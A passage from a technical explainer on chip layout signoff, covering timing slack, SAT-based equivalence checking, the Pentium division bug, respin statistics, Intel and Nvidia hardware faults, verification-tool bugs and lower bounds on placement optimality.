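In Silicon Sprint AUC's block, the worst voltage drop was 0.8 millivolts from a 1.60-volt supply, or 0.05%. The tutorial gives 2–5% as the usual limit. The check assumed steady currents (a static check), so it would not show a brief dip when many gates switch at once.

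Electromigration checks also use the currents, comparing the current in each wire with a limit for the wire's size and material, above which the wire would wear out too soon. A layout can meet its clock target when new and still fail this check. Macro positions affect both results, since macros can block the direct route for a power line and concentrate current in the remaining lines.

### A pass mark and a measure of speed

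A layout passes the timing check if its slack is zero or more, and the size of the slack indicates how fast the layout could run. Placement 1 needs 0.78 ns for the signal and 0.05 ns for setup, so its shortest possible clock period is 0.83 ns, which corresponds to about 1.20 gigahertz. Placement 2 needs 1.03 ns in total, which limits it to about 0.97 gigahertz. It fails at 1 gigahertz but could still work in a slower product.

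A design with setup failures can still be usable at a slower clock, as placement 2 shows. Wang and colleagues therefore put it a little too strongly when they write that a design which misses its timing "remains unusable even if it is functionally correct", though this is right for a fixed clock target and for hold failures at any speed. Their benchmark also measures how far a design misses, using an effective clock period equal to the target period minus the WNS. They set the WNS to zero for any design that passes, so beating the target does not shorten the effective period.

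Engineers often handle the two roles in order. In *Retrieve, Schedule, Reflect* (2026), a system that optimises chip layouts must first bring the worst slack to zero or above, and then tries to reduce area and power. A tool working this way may use up slack on purpose, for example by replacing a fast gate with a smaller one that uses less power, so a layout with more slack isn't necessarily better. A layout's slack also doesn't show the highest clock speed it could have reached, because the tool might have produced a faster layout if it had been given a stricter target.

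The highest clock speed also depends on the corner. Based on the slack between registers and the most pessimistic wires, the encryption block could run at about 42 MHz with slow transistors and about 81 MHz with typical ones. To compare two layouts fairly, engineers need to use the same constraints, corners and tools for both. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025), Cheng and colleagues set a target period of 1.3 ns for the Ariane processor in a 45 nm technology, and every placement missed it, including the human expert's. None would have passed signoff at that speed, but engineers could still rank them by slack.

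## Checking that the logic is unchanged

A placer cannot change what a circuit computes, because moving a macro doesn't alter which gate feeds which, but the tools that finish the layout can. Placement 2 of the small circuit missed its clock target by 0.03 ns. To fix this without moving the macro, a later tool might enlarge the OR gate, put a buffer partway along the detour, or rearrange the gates. A poor placement therefore tends to lead to more changes in the netlist.

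All of these changes should preserve the logic, but the programs that make them have bugs, and engineers also edit netlists by hand late in a project. LVS compares the layout only with the changed netlist, so engineers use equivalence checking to compare that netlist with the original RTL. Equivalence checking is a mathematical proof that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function.

### Comparing two circuits one register at a time

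A block with 100 one-bit registers can in principle be in 2^100 states, too many to check one by one. Equivalence checkers usually avoid this by pairing each register in one description with its counterpart in the other, often by name. For each pair, the tool compares the two registers' logic cones. A register's logic cone is all the gates that feed its input, traced back to the previous registers or the block's outside pins.

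If the paired registers start with the same values and every pair of cones computes the same function, the registers will hold the same values after one tick, and therefore after any number of ticks, so the tool doesn't have to check the circuit tick by tick.

To compare two cones, the tool joins them into a circuit called a miter. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the construction. Both cones receive the same inputs, and each pair of corresponding outputs goes into an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which gives 1 only when its two inputs differ. If there are several pairs, an OR gate combines the XOR results. The cones are equivalent if the miter's output is 0 for every possible input.

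The tool then turns the miter into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Each gate becomes a few short conditions. For an OR gate with inputs b and c and output x, they are:

(x or not b) and (x or not c) and (b or c or not x)

All three conditions hold exactly when x equals b OR c. A final condition requires the miter's output to be 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy every condition, they give an input on which the two circuits differ. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent.

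### Rewriting the small circuit

Suppose a layout tool rewrites (a AND b) OR (a AND c) as a AND (b OR c). The new version has two gates instead of three, and signal a passes through one gate instead of two. A tool with a bug might instead produce a OR (b AND c).

| a | b | c | Original | a AND (b OR c) | a OR (b AND c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
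| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A solver can prove that the correct rewrite matches the original without checking every row of the truth table. The XOR gate outputs 1 only if one version outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. If the rewrite outputs 1, then a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, so one of the original's AND gates outputs 1, which makes the original output 1. If the original outputs 1, then one of its AND gates does, so a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, and the rewrite also outputs 1. The two versions therefore always agree, and no input can make the miter output 1.

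For the faulty rewrite, the solver might return a = 1, b = 0, c = 0. An engineer can put those values into both versions and see that the outputs differ, without trusting the solver.

The check can also reject a harmless change. If a tool replaced b OR c with b XOR c, the two would differ only when b and c are both 1, and the rest of the chip might never set both at once. A checker that looks at one cone at a time doesn't take the rest of the chip into account, so it reports a difference, much as timing analysis reports a false path. An engineer can set the checker to ignore that combination, but the proof then depends on the engineer being right that it never occurs.

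### Why shared structure makes the proof easier

A cone with 64 inputs has 2^64 rows in its table, and a program testing a billion rows a second would take more than 500 years to check them all. SAT solvers are much faster on most circuits, because one deduction can rule out a vast number of rows. But nobody knows a method that is fast on every circuit, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

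Two versions of a netlist usually have a lot in common, since the design tools change some gates and leave the rest. Checkers use this overlap in a technique called sweeping. The checker first feeds the same random inputs to both circuits and records which internal points always have matching values. It then tries to prove each of these pairs equivalent, starting near the inputs, and merges the two points if it succeeds. Later proofs can start from the merged points instead of going back to the inputs. By the time the checker reaches the outputs, there may be little left to prove.

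If synthesis has restructured the logic heavily, fewer internal points match. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) describes this loss of similarity and adds that regions dense with XOR gates remain hard to solve. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, so a solver that finds one 0 can often ignore the other input. An XOR gate's output always depends on both inputs, so the solver has to know both. Adders and multipliers contain long chains of XOR gates.

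Multipliers are notoriously hard to check because they can add up the partial products in several quite different ways. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers had equivalent middle output bits, while exact probability-based simulation took 4 minutes.

The simulation method gives each input a probability of being 1 and calculates the probability that the output is 1. An inverter turns p into 1 − p, and an AND gate multiplies its two inputs' probabilities. The method chooses the input probabilities so that two circuits with different logic can't give the same output probability, as they might with ordinary probabilities. This takes a lot of memory, because the number at each point in the circuit needs 2^N bits for N inputs. For the 32 inputs of a 16-bit multiplier, that is half a gigabyte per point, and for 64 inputs it would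 be over two billion gigabytes.

Chen and colleagues tried both methods on an industrial arithmetic circuit. Using random simulation, they found 113 pairs of internal points that appeared to match, or 48 after removing repeats. The SAT solver could not prove 10 of the 48, even with an hour for each, but exact simulation proved all 10 in about two minutes each at most. Exact simulation failed on 16 others that the SAT solver proved in under a hundredth of a second. Their combined tool selects a method based on how dense the XOR chains are. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it proved 23 more than the checker in ABC, a widely used academic tool.

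Retiming, in which a tool repairs a slow path by moving a register to the other side of some logic, causes a different problem. In placement 2, the tool could move register B from after the OR gate to before it if the next stage had time to spare. B would become two registers, one for each AND gate's output, and the OR gate would combine their values after the tick instead of before it. If the new registers started with suitable values, the rest of the chip would receive the same values at the same ticks, but neither new register would have a counterpart in the original.

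The tool then has to compare the circuits over time. *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) describes a miter for circuits with registers, in which the tool must show that the output stays 0 at every tick as well as for every input. That can require working out which combinations of register values can occur, which is usually much harder than comparing two cones.

### When the tool cannot decide

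A checker can prove two cones equivalent, find an input on which they differ, or run out of time or memory. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes specialised SAT solvers for circuit equivalence that return "UNKNOWN" in the last case. An unknown result does not count as a pass, even if a million random inputs have shown no difference.

Engineers can allow more time, try another method, or split a hard cone at an internal point and prove the parts separately. They can also have the layout tool make the change in smaller steps and check each one. If all of that fails, they may have to rely on simulation, which covers only the inputs they try.

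The checker may not reach an answer if a designer, human or machine, produces a circuit very unlike the reference and can't explain the steps in between. A record of those steps would help, and nobody would need to trust it, because the checker could prove that each step leaves the logic unchanged.

The solver might have a bug too. If it reports a difference, anyone can test the input it found. If it reports no difference, it can write out its deductions as a certificate that a simple checker can use to confirm the answer, so no one has to trust the solver. Some of the solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* produce such certificates, which end with a contradiction that a separate program can verify.

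### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

AlphaChip only moves macros, but Google has also used a machine-learning system to change the logic itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. One of the agent's tasks was to reduce the area and power of a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit.

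According to *AlphaEvolve*, the agent found a simple rewrite of the circuit's Verilog, a language for writing RTL, that removed unnecessary bits. The paper doesn't show the code, so this example is invented. The product of two 8-bit numbers always fits in 16 bits. If a circuit used 18 bits for it, the top two would always be 0 and an engineer could delete them.

According to Google's paper, the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" and TPU designers validated the change, but the paper doesn't name the methods. Equivalence checking would be an obvious choice, with the old Verilog as the reference. Equivalence can be hard to prove for arithmetic circuits, but removing a few bits would probably leave most of this circuit's structure intact, so the proof might well be manageable.

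Google integrated the rewrite into an upcoming TPU. According to the paper, synthesis tools later in the flow independently made the same improvement, so the finished gates might have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. The clearest benefit was having the simplification earlier, in code that engineers could read.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In the post, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says the agent proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. The post doesn't describe the circuit or explain how anyone verified it, and it doesn't give the size of the saving.

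This is a bigger claim than removing unnecessary bits, and there is less public evidence for it. A solver can check a circuit even if people find it counterintuitive, but the proof could be harder if the new circuit shares little structure with the old one. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's engineers had that difficulty.

### The Pentium's division table

An equivalence check can't show that the reference is right. If the small circuit's specification called for a OR (b AND c) and someone wrote (a AND b) OR (a AND c) in the RTL, the rewrite to a AND (b OR c) would still pass.

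Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a mistake in its division circuit. It divided in base 4, producing one digit of the answer at each step. Each digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the circuit calculated:

next remainder = 4 × (remainder − digit × divisor)

The negative digits let a later step correct a digit that was slightly too large, but the method works only while the remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. The circuit took each digit from a lookup table. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* explained in December 1994 that the circuit used seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to choose one of 2,048 table entries.

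Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Suppose the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor. With the digit 2, the next remainder is 4 × (2.6 − 2) = 2.4 times the divisor, which is within the limit. With the digit 0, it is 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 times the divisor, which is too large for any later digit to bring back within the limit.

Only about one in 9 billion random divisions reached a faulty entry, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). One reason is that, to reach one, the divisor must have six consecutive ones in particular binary positions, which Edelman (1997) proves in a new way. Intel found the fault in internal testing in May 1994, after the chip was on sale. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed it independently that autumn when his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

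Accounts conflict on where the error arose. Intel's white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), attributes the error to a script that left out a few entries when it copied the finished table into the hardware. Robert Colwell, who led the design of a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk a table inherited from the earlier 486 chip and relied on a faulty proof that this was safe.

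*Intel's $475 million error* rejects both accounts, based on an examination of the transistors under a microscope. The Pentium's table could not have come from the 486, which had no such table. It was missing 16 entries, not five, although division could never reach the other 11. All 16 lay along one boundary, where the table followed the wrong mathematical line.

The line was wrong because of a shortcut in the adder. To save time, the circuit used a truncated remainder to look up entries in the table, which could point to an entry one row too low, a difference of 1/8. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8. They seem to have lowered the top one too, which was a mistake because division could still reach the entries just above the lowered line.

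This is an inference, because the transistors show only what the table contained and not how it was produced. The inference is strong, since a copying error would be unlikely to drop exactly the entries between two mathematical lines. The article suggests that Intel's "script" may have been the program that generated the table, in which case the white paper would be misleading rather than false.

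Whether equivalence checking could have caught the fault depends on how it arose. If a script had dropped entries from a correct table, comparing the hardware with that table would have exposed the fault. If engineers had made a mistake while shrinking a correct table, comparing the old table with the new one would have exposed it. But if the table was already wrong when they generated it, the gates and the layout reproduced the error, and both comparisons would have passed.

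The Pentium had a built-in circuit for testing its division table. It read out every entry, combined the results into a checksum and compared that with the expected value. The test could catch a broken transistor but not the division bug, because the table held the values its designers intended. To find the mistake, someone had to check those values against the mathematics of division.

Intel repaired the table by putting a 2 in every unused entry. This removed the faulty boundary and cut the table from 112 rows of transistors to 74. An equivalence check of the two tables would find many differences, most of them in entries that division never uses, but it would not show which table was right.

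## Faults that pass every signoff check

The Pentium's division table contained errors before anyone drew the layout, so a layout that matched the table reproduced them. Other chips have passed signoff and failed for different reasons. Engineers often find the fault when they test the first chips back from the factory. They then correct the design, pay for new masks and manufacture the chip again, which they call a respin.

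### How often first chips need a respin

Siemens, which sells chip-verification software, has surveyed engineers about respins with Wilson Research Group since 2007. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster reports that only 5% of respondents on IC/ASIC projects, which make chips with fixed logic, had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey covers FPGAs, whose logic can be reconfigured after manufacture, separately. It measures success by the number of spins a chip needs before production (Siemens, *Part 12*, 2022), so first-silicon success means the chip needed only one.

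Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports a sample of 604 people, 320 of whom worked on IC/ASIC projects. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people. With sampling error, the true figure would be roughly 3% to 8%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall from 14.4%.

A change in who answered might explain some of it. Participation was particularly strong among people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. The survey also counts people rather than chips, so several colleagues could report the same respin.

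The longer trend is less certain. The success rate was 32% in 2020, according to Dempsey's *Analog surges as cause of IC respins* (2020), and 24% in 2022. But Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that in 2024 the survey switched from recruiting through industry mailing lists to using a provider that screened people for relevant experience. It warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent.

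Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the 2024 survey's own report, contradicts this. It says that year's sample came from "multiple acquired industry lists". If so, the recruitment method changed between 2024 and 2026, and even the fall from 14.4% to 5% comes from comparing two differently chosen groups. The success rate has probably fallen, but the size of the fall is doubtful.

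A respin isn't always a failure. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the tool vendor Synopsys says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that has budgeted for a respin may send out an early version knowing it has faults, so that its programmers can start work on real hardware.

Foster cautions against any single explanation, such as a shortage of engineers, schedule pressure or larger designs. He thinks the kind of complexity has changed, because chips now combine more processors, software and safety requirements, but says the study doesn't establish that any of these causes respins. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that a finished product can fail because of how its parts interact, even when every block is correct and every formal proof succeeds.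 This is plausible, but also convenient for a company that sells tools for checking such interactions.

### Logic errors and physical errors

Logic errors are the most common cause of respins in the survey. In 2022 analog circuits came next, followed by power consumption, clocking and yield (the proportion of manufactured chips that work), according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. One respin can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100 and can't be used to divide respins neatly into logical and physical ones.

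Analog circuits work with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. Dempsey reports that respondents cited the tuning of these circuits in 41% of cases in 2020, almost twice the 2018 figure. Two years later, Foster found that processes of 7 nm or below accounted for only about 16% of the analog cases. Nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates had needed a respin because of analog problems. Physical faults are evidently common on small chips and older processes too.

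The mix of causes has changed between editions. In a post on an earlier edition, Siemens reported that logic and clocking flaws had become less common since 2012. It attributed the decline in first-silicon success over that period to timing paths that were too slow or too fast, voltage drop, and circuits that mix analog with digital. In 2026, logic errors were still a major cause, alongside firmware, security, power, clocking and timing.

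Most logic errors start in the RTL or the specification. Foster's 2022 analysis lists design errors as the leading root cause, with changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as a common complaint. LVS and equivalence checking can't detect these errors because they compare the layout with descriptions that already contain the errors. Signoff tools do calculate timing and voltage drop, so a respin for either reason suggests that the calculation left something out, someone gave the tool the wrong inputs, or someone waived a violation.

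The published summaries don't give the number of chips that had a clean signoff, so they don't show that 95% of chips pass every check and then fail.

### Five ways a passing layout can fail

| What is wrong | Why the layout passes | What might expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | The layout matches a faulty reference | Checking the specification against the chip's purpose |
| The physical model | The tool doesn't calculate the effect that causes the failure | A more detailed simulation, or stress tests on real chips |
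| The constraints | The tool assumes a speed, voltage or exception that is wrong for the chip in use | Comparing the constraints with how the chip will be used |
| The checking tool | A bug hides a real violation | A second tool with different code |
| Something no rule forbids | No check covers it | Searches for unfamiliar patterns, or yield measurements |

A real failure may belong in more than one row. If a transistor wears out because its voltage is too high, the timing model may have left out ageing, the constraints may have given the wrong voltage, and the rule deck may have had no rule about voltage. The last row also includes deliberately hidden circuits, which can pass if their shapes are legal and the reference netlist contains them.

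Companies rarely publish enough detail for anyone to trace a chip failure to its source with confidence, but Intel and Nvidia have each said more than usual about physical faults in chips they had already mass-produced.

### Intel's Cougar Point chipset

On 31 January 2011 Intel announced a design error in Cougar Point, a support chip that connected its newest processors to disk drives and other devices. Some of the chip's SATA ports, which drives plug into, could degrade over time. Intel stopped shipping the chip, which had been on sale for a few weeks. It estimated that repairs and replacements would cost $700 million and that it would lose $300 million in revenue.

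According to AnandTech, a hardware news site citing Intel, the fault was in one transistor in the clock circuit for the chip's four slower SATA ports. The transistor had very thin insulation under its gate, and the design applied too high a voltage to the transistor. It leaked more current than expected, and the leakage could grow until the ports failed. Intel expected roughly 5% to 15% of the chips to fail over three years, depending on use.

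The transistor was left over from an earlier design and the chip didn't need it. Intel repaired the chip by changing a metal layer so the transistor no longer received voltage.

DRC would not have flagged the thin-insulation transistor, since it is a legal set of shapes. LVS would also have passed if the schematic contained the same transistor with the same connections, which seems likely for a part carried over from an older design. Timing analysis normally uses the delays of new transistors, so it would not have shown the gradual failure.

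An electrical rule check might have caught it. The check traces which supply voltage can reach each transistor and compares it with the limit for that type. If a transistor rated for 1.0 volt can receive 1.8 volts, for example, the tool reports a violation even though the shapes and connections are correct. Stress testing can also expose such a fault, because raised voltage and temperature make a chip age faster.

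Intel hasn't disclosed the voltages involved, whether it ran an electrical rule check on this circuit, or why its pre-launch tests missed the problem. According to the public account, the fault came from reusing an older design, which is usually the cautious choice.

### Intel's unstable desktop processors

Some of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors, sold from late 2022, began to crash after months of use. In July 2024 Intel said the processors had been running at too high a voltage, partly because of an error in their microcode, the low-level software built into a processor. That September it traced the instability to a clock-tree circuit in the processor cores that aged quickly at high voltage and temperature.

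Intel called the problem "Vmin shift". Vmin is the lowest voltage at which a processor works reliably at a given speed. As the circuit aged, Vmin rose, and once it exceeded the voltage the processor received, programs could crash.

Ageing also shifted the clock's duty cycle, the fraction of each period for which the clock signal is high. Suppose a clock has a period of 1.00 ns and is high for half of it. A signal that must arrive between the clock's rise and its fall then has 0.50 ns. If the duty cycle falls to 45%, the signal has only 0.45 ns, so a path that takes 0.47 ns now fails, even though the clock period and the path's wires and gates have not changed.

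Intel listed four conditions that could cause the shift. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended. One microcode algorithm let the fastest models keep running at high speed when they were too hot, and another requested high voltages too often and for too long. Microcode and motherboard firmware could also request raised voltages when the processor was idle or lightly loaded.

A timing analysis that includes ageing might have predicted the failure in Intel's processors, but only with the right voltages and temperatures as inputs. The layout doesn't contain them, because microcode and motherboard settings determine the voltage after the chip has been sold. An engineer could run the analysis correctly with the intended voltages and find no problem in a chip that would later run at higher ones. Intel hasn't said whether this happened, and it hasn't published the circuit's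 design limits or the proportion of processors that failed.

Intel responded with microcode updates, one of which limited voltage requests above 1.55 volts, and extended the warranty by two years. The updates could slow further ageing but couldn't repair damaged processors. They didn't change the layout, so whether it was good enough depended partly on software that signoff doesn't examine.

Intel also confirmed a separate manufacturing problem in some early 13th-generation processors, oxidation in the vertical connections between metal layers. Intel said it had dealt with the problem in 2023 and could link only a small number of the instability reports to it. No check of the layout file could have found this fault, because the layout didn't cause it.

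### Nvidia's change to the Blackwell mask

In August 2024 Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask for Blackwell, its new AI processor, to improve production yield. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said no functional changes had been necessary. In October he called the problem a design flaw that was "100% Nvidia's fault", and said the chips worked but the yield had been low.

A layout can pass every check and still have a low yield, because the checks give a yes or no while yield depends on very small probabilities. Suppose a chip has a billion copies of one kind of contact and needs all of them to work. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the fraction of good chips is:

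yield = (1 − p)^1,000,000,000 ≈ exp(−1,000,000,000 × p)

About 90% of the chips work if p is one in ten billion, but only about 37% work if p is one in a billion. The contact could satisfy the same enclosure rule in both cases, because a design rule sets a minimum dimension, not a failure rate.

Nvidia hasn't disclosed what was wrong with Blackwell. Press and analyst reports at the time pointed to the connection between the processor's two large pieces of silicon, or to materials in the package that expand by different amounts when heated. If a pattern printed badly, a lithography simulation or a pattern search like GlobalFoundries' DRC+ might have found it. If the package bent or strained the silicon, engineers would have needed a mechanical and thermal simulation of the whole assembly. Both explanations fit Huang's statement that the chips worked, so it isn't publicly known which check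 was missing, or whether Nvidia ran it and misjudged the result.

### Bugs in synthesis and checking tools

Neither Intel nor Nvidia blamed a design tool, but researchers have found bugs in such tools by feeding them random inputs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) wrote a program that generates random but valid Verilog. They ran each piece of code through a synthesis tool and used an equivalence checker to compare the resulting netlist with the original. When the two differed, another program cut the code down to a short example that still triggered the bug.

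Herklotz and Wickerson tested four synthesis tools on random code. All except Intel's Quartus Prime produced netlists that computed something different from the code. They reported eleven bugs to the tools' developers. Random code contains combinations that an engineer would seldom write, so the results don't show how often real designs are affected. The tools were also for FPGAs, although Yosys, one of the three that produced wrong netlists, is common in open-source flows for ordinary chips too.

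If a synthesis tool produces a wrong netlist, an equivalence check can usually find the error before tape-out. A bug in the checker is worse, since there may be no later check to catch it. Many verification tools rely on SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to formulas about numbers, text and other data. *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) tested two leading SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC4.

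To know the right answer to each test in advance, the researchers took two formulas known to both have a solution, or to both have none, and merged them in a way that preserved the answer. If the solver gave a different answer for the merged formula, it had a bug. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which could make a solver give a wrong answer. The bugs were in the parts that handle arithmetic and text, so they are weak evidence about the simpler formulas in gate-level equivalence checks, but they show that mature, widely used solvers can report a false proof.

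Repeatable results can still be wrong, since a signoff tool with a bug in its spacing check would miss the same violation on every run. Vendors sometimes offer repeatability as a reason to trust their tools. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence For Trusted IC Signoff*, Siemens says that it keeps AI out of the core calculations of Calibre, its signoff tool, so that repeated runs always give the same result. This helps engineers reproduce a result or investigate a violation.

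A second tool gives more protection if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each tool misses one fault in 100. If their misses are unrelated, about one fault in 10,000 will get past both. But if half of each tool's misses come from the same ambiguous sentence in the factory's rules, at least one in 200 will.

Shared mistakes are common. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of 27 programs written separately to the same specification, each run on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and people tend to misread the same specification in the same places. These causes probably affect checking tools too, although the programmers in the experiment were students and the task was not chip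 design.

Two tools from different vendors are less independent than they look if the same factory team wrote their rule decks or if they share code for reading Verilog. A second tool is most useful when it uses a different method or reference. Checking a solver's certificate with a separate program helps for the same reason.

### Are unusual machine-made layouts riskier?

No published study seems to compare how often machine-placed and human-placed chips fail after a clean signoff. The summaries of the Siemens survey don't separate chips by how their macros were placed. Google has manufactured several generations of TPUs with AlphaChip's help, which shows that such layouts can work, but it hasn't released their respin counts or field failure rates.

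There is some reason to expect more trouble from an unusual layout, because factories add many of their rules after something has gone wrong, so the rules cover familiar layouts best. Some chipmakers generate random layouts that obey every rule, then simulate or print them to find bad patterns before a customer's design contains one. This suggests that unusual shapes can cause problems even when they are legal. Experienced engineers may also avoid certain arrangements out of habit, including some that no rule forbids, but a program that minimises a score will not avoid them unless the score penalises them. A program trained directly against a checker would be pushed even more strongly towards layouts with faults the checker misses.

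This argument is weaker for AlphaChip, which draws no shapes itself, so the factory has probably made most of the small-scale patterns in its layouts many times before. An odd placement is more likely to cause trouble over larger distances, for example by crowding wires into a narrow channel, concentrating current in part of the power grid or putting several hot macros side by side. Signoff tools calculate the first two effects, though only as well as their models and inputs allow. Heat depends more on the chip's workload and cooling, so its effects are easier to miscalculate.

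The Intel and Nvidia cases also suggest that a familiar origin doesn't make a layout safe. Neither company attributed its faults to a machine-made layout, and the Cougar Point transistor came from an earlier design that people at Intel knew. An old mistake can remain in a conventional layout because nobody thinks the layout needs another check.

Rather than wait for chips to fail, a factory could test directly whether signoff misses more faults in machine placements than in human ones. It could take the same blocks with human and machine placements, route both with the same tools, and count the patterns in each that it has never printed. It could then run detailed lithography, heat and ageing simulations on both and compare the problems that signoff had missed. If the machine placements had no more of these problems, there would be little reason to give them extra checks just because a machine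 made them.

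## Why placement quality can be measured but not certified as best

A layout can pass signoff, work for years and still use more power or area than a better placement would. Tools routinely measure its wirelength, area, slack and power, but these measurements apply only to that layout. To prove that no better layout exists, a tool would have to rule out every untried layout, and no tool can do that for a full-size block.

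### Proving that nothing is better

Suppose someone asks whether a block has a placement with at most 50 metres of wire. Presenting such a placement proves that it does, and a simple program can check the total by adding up the wire lengths. A proof that no such placement exists has to rule out every arrangement, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for every circuit.

The Ariane test processor has 133 macros, all the same size. If there were 133 slots for them, they could be arranged in 133 × 132 × … × 1 ways, or about 10^226. A computer testing a billion billion arrangements per second would need about 10^208 seconds to test them all.

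The best placement is hard to find partly because there are so many possible arrangements, and partly because moving a macro shortens some wires and lengthens others by amounts that depend on the positions of everything else. A list of 133 names also has about 10^226 possible orders, but a computer can sort it almost instantly because comparing two names shows which goes first, wherever the others are.

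Macro placement is NP-hard, as Cheng and colleagues note. Anyone with a fast method that always found the best placement could use it to solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, including the formulas that SAT solvers work on, so such a method probably doesn't exist. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out proving that a placement is the best one for a particular block.

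Equivalence checkers also prove that something doesn't exist, in their case an input that makes two circuits give different outputs, but they can use the structure the two circuits share. A proof that no better placement exists can't do this, because there is no second placement to compare with the first.

### Lower bounds

A partial proof is still useful. Let U be the cost of the best placement found so far, and L a lower bound, a number that no placement can beat. The optimality gap is:

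gap = (U − L) / L

If a placement's wirelength U is 120 metres and the lower bound L is 100 metres, the placement is at most 20% above the optimum. It might also be optimal, because L can be lower than the shortest wirelength any placement can achieve.

One simple lower bound on total wire length treats each wire separately. Suppose all modules are squares of side 1 on a grid, and a wire's length is the width plus height of the rectangle around the centres it joins. A wire between two modules has a length of at least 1, so if one module has separate wires to eight others, the bound is 8. But only four modules can sit directly beside it. The other four wires have a length of at least 2, so the true minimum is 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 12, and even a perfect placement is 50% above the bound. A real block has a vast number of such conflicts, and this bound accounts for none of them. Tighter bounds account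 for many wires together, but they take much longer to calculate and can still be far too low.

Programs that solve small problems exactly also depend on bounds. They fix the position of one module and calculate a lower bound for all arrangements with that position. If the bound is no better than a placement they already have, they discard the whole group. Otherwise they fix another module and repeat. They can discard very little if the bound is loose.

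*Table 1 Results of various algorithms on the placement problem* shows what was known about one set of test problems in 1992. Researchers knew the optimum for 12 modules, but not for 15. For 30 modules, the first published result had a score of 3,093 (lower is better), and simulated annealing had reduced it to 3,062. In 2000, at least eight years after that result was found, Kurt Anstreicher and colleagues proved that it was optimal, using about seven years' worth of computing spread over hundreds of machines.

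In some narrower problems, the bound equals the best result. *Provably Optimal HBT Legalization in Seconds* (2026) assigns terminals, the tiny contacts between two stacked chips, to permitted sites. A two-terminal example shows how a certificate can work. Terminal 1 is 1 micrometre from site A and 3 from site B. Terminal 2 is 2 from A and 6 from B. A program that always takes the shortest move first would send terminal 1 to A and terminal 2 to B, for a total of 7 micrometres. The opposite assignment totals 3 + 2 = 5 micrometres.

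We can prove that 5 is the minimum by adding 2 to each terminal's distance to site A. Terminal 1's distance is then at least 3 at either site, and terminal 2's is at least 4, so the total is at least 7. Only one terminal can use A, so at most 2 of that total was added, and the real total distance is at least 5. Anyone can check this proof without knowing how the assignment was found.

In one of the paper's cases, with 4,934 terminals and 61,256 sites, the lower bound and the actual cost agreed to within rounding error, and a program checked the certificate in 22 seconds. A greedy method's result was 43.6% above the optimum. Another quick method had already come within 0.001% of the optimum, so the certificate didn't improve on its result but did show that further searching would be pointless.

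The two-terminal proof works because each terminal's wire length depends only on its own site. The length of a wire between two macros depends on both positions, so a separate number for each site can't generally account for it.

### Circuits built around a known answer

Researchers can get around the missing bound by starting from the answer. Chang, Cong and Xie (2003), in *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms*, did this with test circuits called PEKO (Placement Example with Known Optimal wirelength). Their program packs equal-sized modules into a nearly square grid. It then adds wires one at a time, each joining modules inside the smallest rectangle that can hold them. For a wire with n pins, the minimum length is:

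⌈√n⌉ + ⌈n / ⌈√n⌉⌉ − 2

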